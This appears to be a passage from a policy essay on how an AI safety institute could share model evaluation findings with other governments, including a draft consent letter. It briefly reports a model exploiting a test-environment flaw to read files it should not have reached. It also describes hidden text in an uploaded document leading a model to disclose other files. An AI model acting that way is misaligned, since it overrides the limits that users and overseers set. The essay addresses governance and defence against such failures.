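Public purchasing could supply some of the missing reward. United Nations agencies buy prequalified medicines, which gives manufacturers a reason to open their files to WHO. A government could similarly refuse to buy an AI model for its tax office unless the developer let it read AISI's findings. One small contract might not cover the developer's legal costs, but a regional bloc or a development bank that pays for software could set the same condition for several countries at once.

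Rules for particular industries may be easier to use than a new AI law. The Emirates' central bank issued guidance in 2026 requiring financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. If the central bank accepted a shared AISI report as part of that review, the developer would face fewer separate reviews, and the banks would get better evidence than most could produce themselves.

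A government could also ban a model until the developer consented to sharing the report. This would probably work for the EU and fail for most small countries. A country with no testers could only threaten to go without the model, whereas South Africa can threaten a full review. The country's residents might then use an open-weight model that nobody there had tested either.

Fewer repeated tests would be a more welcome reward. CEPA, a policy think tank, warns that companies could face overlapping evaluations with conflicting standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies would prefer some harmonisation between institutes. The European Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, and Canada plans to expand its institute, so requests for access are likely to increase. A developer might gladly let ten governments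 read one AISI report if those governments then asked for fewer tests of their own.

That offer matters only if it comes from a government that could otherwise run the tests itself. A country without testers has no tests to give up, but it could join a group that includes countries with testers. If a developer wanted Canada and the EU to accept AISI's results, Canada and the EU could ask the developer to let group members without testers read the same report.

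The Frontier Model Forum relies on reciprocity, since each member can learn about attacks that the others have seen. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It credits the exchange with making members' models safer but gives no measurements.

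So developers will give dangerous material even to direct competitors if they get something useful back. The Forum wants to explore sharing with governments too, but most governments have less to offer. They could perhaps supply reports of local misuse, or test safeguards in languages the developer's staff do not speak.

### Consent before the results are known

The WHO procedures are for sharing reports on products that an agency has approved. A regulator that receives one knows that the overall verdict was favourable and reads it for the details. An AI institute does not approve models, and the finding a government most needs may be that a model's safeguards failed, which is the finding a developer has the least reason to release.

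According to CEPA, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. If every developer has such findings, sharing them need not single anyone out. But a developer that agreed to share when its competitors did not could still look worse than they did, which is another reason to put the same condition to all of them.

Developers publish some bad news. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models discloses that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic chose to publish this incident, which it rated as low severity, but a government cannot assume that it would do the same for a more serious failure.

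*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that aims to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level that poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This information "may include" evaluation results, subject to confidentiality. The wording lets the developer decide which governments are appropriate and how much they see.

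A developer could instead sign its consent before testing begins, when neither side knows the results. It could not then release only the favorable reports. However, a developer that cannot block a report's release might try harder to influence its contents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that evaluators already face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. Standard terms would help somewhat, since AISI could not offer one developer a more lenient letter in return for earlier access.

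### The 2020 attack on the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems while it was assessing Covid-19 vaccines. EMA traced the breach to a single IT application. The attackers mainly sought data on Covid-19 medicines and vaccines, and they opened documents belonging to other organisations. EMA informed the companies it knew to be affected.

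Some of the stolen material, including confidential emails about the vaccine evaluations, appeared online in January. EMA said the attackers had manipulated documents (Mezher, 2021, *Cyberattack*). It later explained that individual emails were authentic, but that the attackers had selected messages from different users, combined screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles. EMA thought this could undermine trust in vaccines.

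The documents also contained real scientific concerns. According to NHS's *The EMA covid-19 data leak*, which summarises an investigation by the medical journal BMJ, regulators had worried because some early batches of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine contained unexpectedly low quantities of intact mRNA, which carries the instructions that make the vaccine work. Relying regulators most want to read about doubts like these, which are also easy to present as evidence of a cover-up.

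A confidentiality undertaking would not have stopped the attack, because it binds only those who sign it. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an entry in a catalogue of cyber incidents, cites a Dutch newspaper's report that Russian and Chinese hackers had gained access. The victim was a reference agency with far more staff than most of the regulators that receive its reports. If it could not keep these documents safe, even a sincere assurance from a small ministry that its procedures are adequate is weak evidence that it could stop a capable attacker.

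Undertakings also do little about mistakes. The same month, Belgium's budget secretary, Eva De Bleeker, tweeted the confidential prices the EU had negotiated for Covid-19 vaccines. *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines* recounts that the tweet soon disappeared, but the list was already public. A clause requiring recipients to destroy documents would not have made the prices confidential again.

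The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 69, the number of regulators in WHO's first procedure at the end of 2025, it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%. The 1% is invented, but a large enough group would probably leak something eventually, even if it were fairly careful.

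The harm from a leak therefore depends on what it contains. The European agency could answer the manipulated emails by pointing to its published assessment reports and to the official laboratories that check each batch of vaccine. An AI institute could answer a doctored summary in the same way, and could sign its reports digitally so that recipients could detect changes. But if thieves obtained the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards, only the developer could stop it from working, by fixing the model, and other developers might have to fix theirs too.

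### Proposals for sharing across borders

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers the most detailed proposal for the international network of institutes. At the network's first meeting in November 2024, members agreed to share research and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". To judge what is appropriate, Thurnherr asks whether the information is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

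If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share the information by default. This group includes evaluation standards, definitions of AI incidents, and testing software such as AISI's Inspect. If an answer is unclear, they should decide case by case. Thurnherr puts detailed testing methods in this second group, along with evaluation results shared after a model's release. Results shared before release belong in the most sensitive group, which the institutes should keep from the network but might share with a trusted ally.

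The timing rule is sensible, because competitors and attackers gain more from learning about an unreleased model than a released one. But the categories are broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges. A score and a working attack can both be evaluation results, and a government might safely receive the score when it should not yet receive the attack. The framework also treats companies' trust as something an institute might lose by sharing too much, but it has no step for asking the company for permission to share. A written answer could settle many of the unclear cases.

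RUSI argues that without common standards for access and disclosure, each company has to negotiate alone and is more exposed to pressure from governments. A shared standard would give companies a stronger political basis for resisting that pressure. Developers therefore have a good reason to want a common consent letter, even if they dislike some of its clauses.

### A draft consent letter

The hypothetical letter below, from Anthropic to AISI, adapts WHO's model consent letter and the undertakings that go with it. It uses the September 2026 models as its example.

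1. This letter covers your findings on the final snapshot of the model that we offer as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with the safeguards that each had on 1 September 2026.
2. You may share the findings with the officials on the attached list once they have signed the attached confidentiality undertaking.
3. They may receive your main findings, methods and scores. They may read transcripts on a system you control, but may not copy them. You may tell them that a weakness exists, how serious it is and whether we have fixed it, but you may not give them a working attack or transcripts that contain one. We may ask you to wait up to 14 days before you mention a weakness that we are fixing.
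4. They may use the findings to protect computer systems, advise the public and decide how public bodies use the model. They may not use them as evidence for a fine against us or to help our competitors.
5. They may not pass the findings on without our written permission. They may warn people of an immediate danger, but not describe how to cause it.
6. You will show us the report before you share it. Within seven days we may remove trade secrets, but we may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. You will tell recipients what kind of information is missing, why, and whether it affects your conclusions.
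7. We have asked the US government whether it must approve this sharing, and we attach its answer. If it wants to review the report, you will wait 14 days and then send only the parts that do not need approval or already have it.
8. We will tell you and the recipients on the day we release a new version, withdraw this one or significantly change its safeguards. This letter will also cover your findings on the new version unless we object within seven days.
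9. A recipient that suspects a leak must tell you and us within one day. We may then withdraw consent for that recipient. We will not hold you responsible for harm caused by sharing that follows this letter.
10. Our consent to new sharing lasts one year. Recipients may continue to use what they have received for as long as anyone in their country uses the model. They must protect our trade secrets for five years and details of weaknesses indefinitely.

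The first clause has to be exact because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. A test of Mythos shows what a Fable user might achieve after getting past the safeguards, not what Fable normally does. Anthropic also makes test versions with no safeguards, so a report that named only "Claude 5.1" could mislead readers about what AISI tested.

### Clauses a developer would dispute

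Anthropic might not want some countries on the list, perhaps because their governments support a competitor or have poor security. AISI could let Anthropic choose the recipients, as WHO does, but publish the list so that an excluded government would at least know whom to ask. AISI could also let officials from a country with weak security read the whole report on AISI's system instead of sending them a copy.

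The third clause leaves out working attacks, which should remove the strongest objection to sharing. A developer might still fear that news of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers find it. The 14-day delay partly addresses this concern, and some fixes take much less time, as when OpenAI repaired its agent within one business day. Other weaknesses may take months to fix, and a government that already uses the model needs to know about them before then.

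Permitted use would probably be the hardest term to agree on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The Forum's own agreement lists nine permitted uses, all concerning safety or security, such as improving safeguards and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

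A government could hardly promise to ignore evidence that a company had broken the law. As a compromise, the draft would bar the government from using AISI's report as evidence for a fine, but let it use its own legal powers to ask the company for the same facts. A country with no such powers would give up very little by agreeing to this. The Forum also advises against sharing arrangements that automatically trigger duties to report an incident, so the recipient's law might need to treat sharing and incident reporting separately.

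A developer may worry that a minister would call any embarrassing result an "immediate danger" and announce it. The recipient could agree to contact AISI first unless a delay would put lives at risk. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that he could imagine governments sharing a warning even with China if a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Such a warning would need to describe the danger, but not include the transcript that revealed it.

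The redaction clause should be easier to agree on, since OpenAI has accepted similar limits with Apollo Research. The clause on the home government is harder. Anthropic might prefer not to ask the US government a question it could refuse, especially after the restrictions of June. It would be safer to ask before testing, and to ask about kinds of information rather than a particular bad result. The letter cannot bind the US government, but it can show the recipient whether the company is causing the delay. Other countries' laws could also be an obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that rules on moving data across borders can prevent foreign auditors from examining a system remotely, so officials might need legal advice before they read AISI's transcripts from abroad.

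If consent renews automatically for new versions, a developer agrees to share findings about a product it may not yet have built. The developer could argue that a later model might contain more valuable secrets. The seven-day right to object protects the developer without requiring AISI and the recipients to negotiate again every few months. If the developer does object, recipients learn that their information will soon be out of date.

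The developer may think that losing future reports is too light a penalty for a recipient that breaches the letter. WHO's separate agreement with companies goes further. It applies Swiss law and sends disputes to conciliation, then arbitration. An AI letter could copy these terms for trade secrets, because their loss can be valued in money. The terms would help little if an attack leaked, which is the main reason the third clause withholds attacks from recipients.

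The last clause drops WHO's rule that a regulator must stop using a report once the company leaves the procedure. A developer would lose a way to punish a careless government, but it could still refuse to send anything new.

### The letter in use between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, 69 days after the release of the 5.1 models. Suppose that Zambia has nobody who can test a model, but has one adviser who can read a technical report and a tax office that wants to use Fable 5.1. Suppose also that Anthropic signed the letter in August and gave AISI the model on 1 September. (In reality, AISI reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release.)

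| Date in 2026 | Days since release | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 0 | AISI begins testing |
| 15 September | 14 | AISI sends its draft to Anthropic, and the US government begins any review |
| 22 September | 21 | Anthropic returns its redactions |
| 29 September | 28 | AISI sends Zambia the report, or the parts that need no further approval |
| 6 October | 35 | AISI answers questions from all recipients in one call |
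| 20 October | 49 | Zambia decides how the tax office may use the model |
| 9 November | 69 | Anthropic releases version 5.2 and tells the recipients |
| 16 November | 76 | Anthropic's time to object to covering version 5.2 ends |

Zambia might learn from the report that hidden text in an uploaded document made the model disclose other files in 6 of 50 attempts. The adviser could see why this matters to a tax office without reproducing the attack. Until Anthropic fixed the weakness, Zambia could let staff use Fable to draft letters but not to read forms that taxpayers had uploaded.

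If AISI had tested the model only in English, its report would not show how well the model works in other languages. For medicines, WHO uses a bridging report, in which a company explains why evidence gathered elsewhere applies to patients in the new country. Anthropic could write a short equivalent on how Fable handles Bemba and Nyanja, two languages spoken in Zambia. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. A company's own note would be weaker evidence than an AISI test, but the adviser would learn from it what nobody had checked.

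On this timetable, Zambia's report would cover the newest version for 41 days after it arrived, and Zambia's decision would be up to date for 20 days. A decision that took the full 240 days allowed under WHO's second procedure would have come on 29 April 2027, more than five months after version 5.2 came out. Signing the letter early matters just as much, because if Anthropic and AISI had spent ten weeks negotiating it from 1 September, they would have finished one day after that release.

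A delay by the home government could have the same effect. The US government reportedly reversed its request to keep new models from AISI on 11 October. If AISI had begun testing Mythos 5.1 the next day and followed the same steps, its report would have reached Zambia on 9 November, the day Anthropic replaced the model.

An old report would still be partly useful, because new versions are usually at least as capable as the ones they replace. A finding that Fable 5.1 could carry out a certain attack would be a reasonable minimum estimate of what 5.2 could do. Findings about safeguards are less likely to hold for the next version. When Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to 5.1, it said safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. A government could not have known from a report on Fable 5 whether the new safeguards stopped the same attacks.

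The tax office would also have a reason to switch quickly, because Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than 5.1. With the same 28-day process, AISI's full report on the new version would not arrive until 7 December. AISI could first repeat only the test behind Zambia's decision, which used hidden text in a document, and send a one-page result. Until then, Zambia could keep its restriction on uploaded forms.
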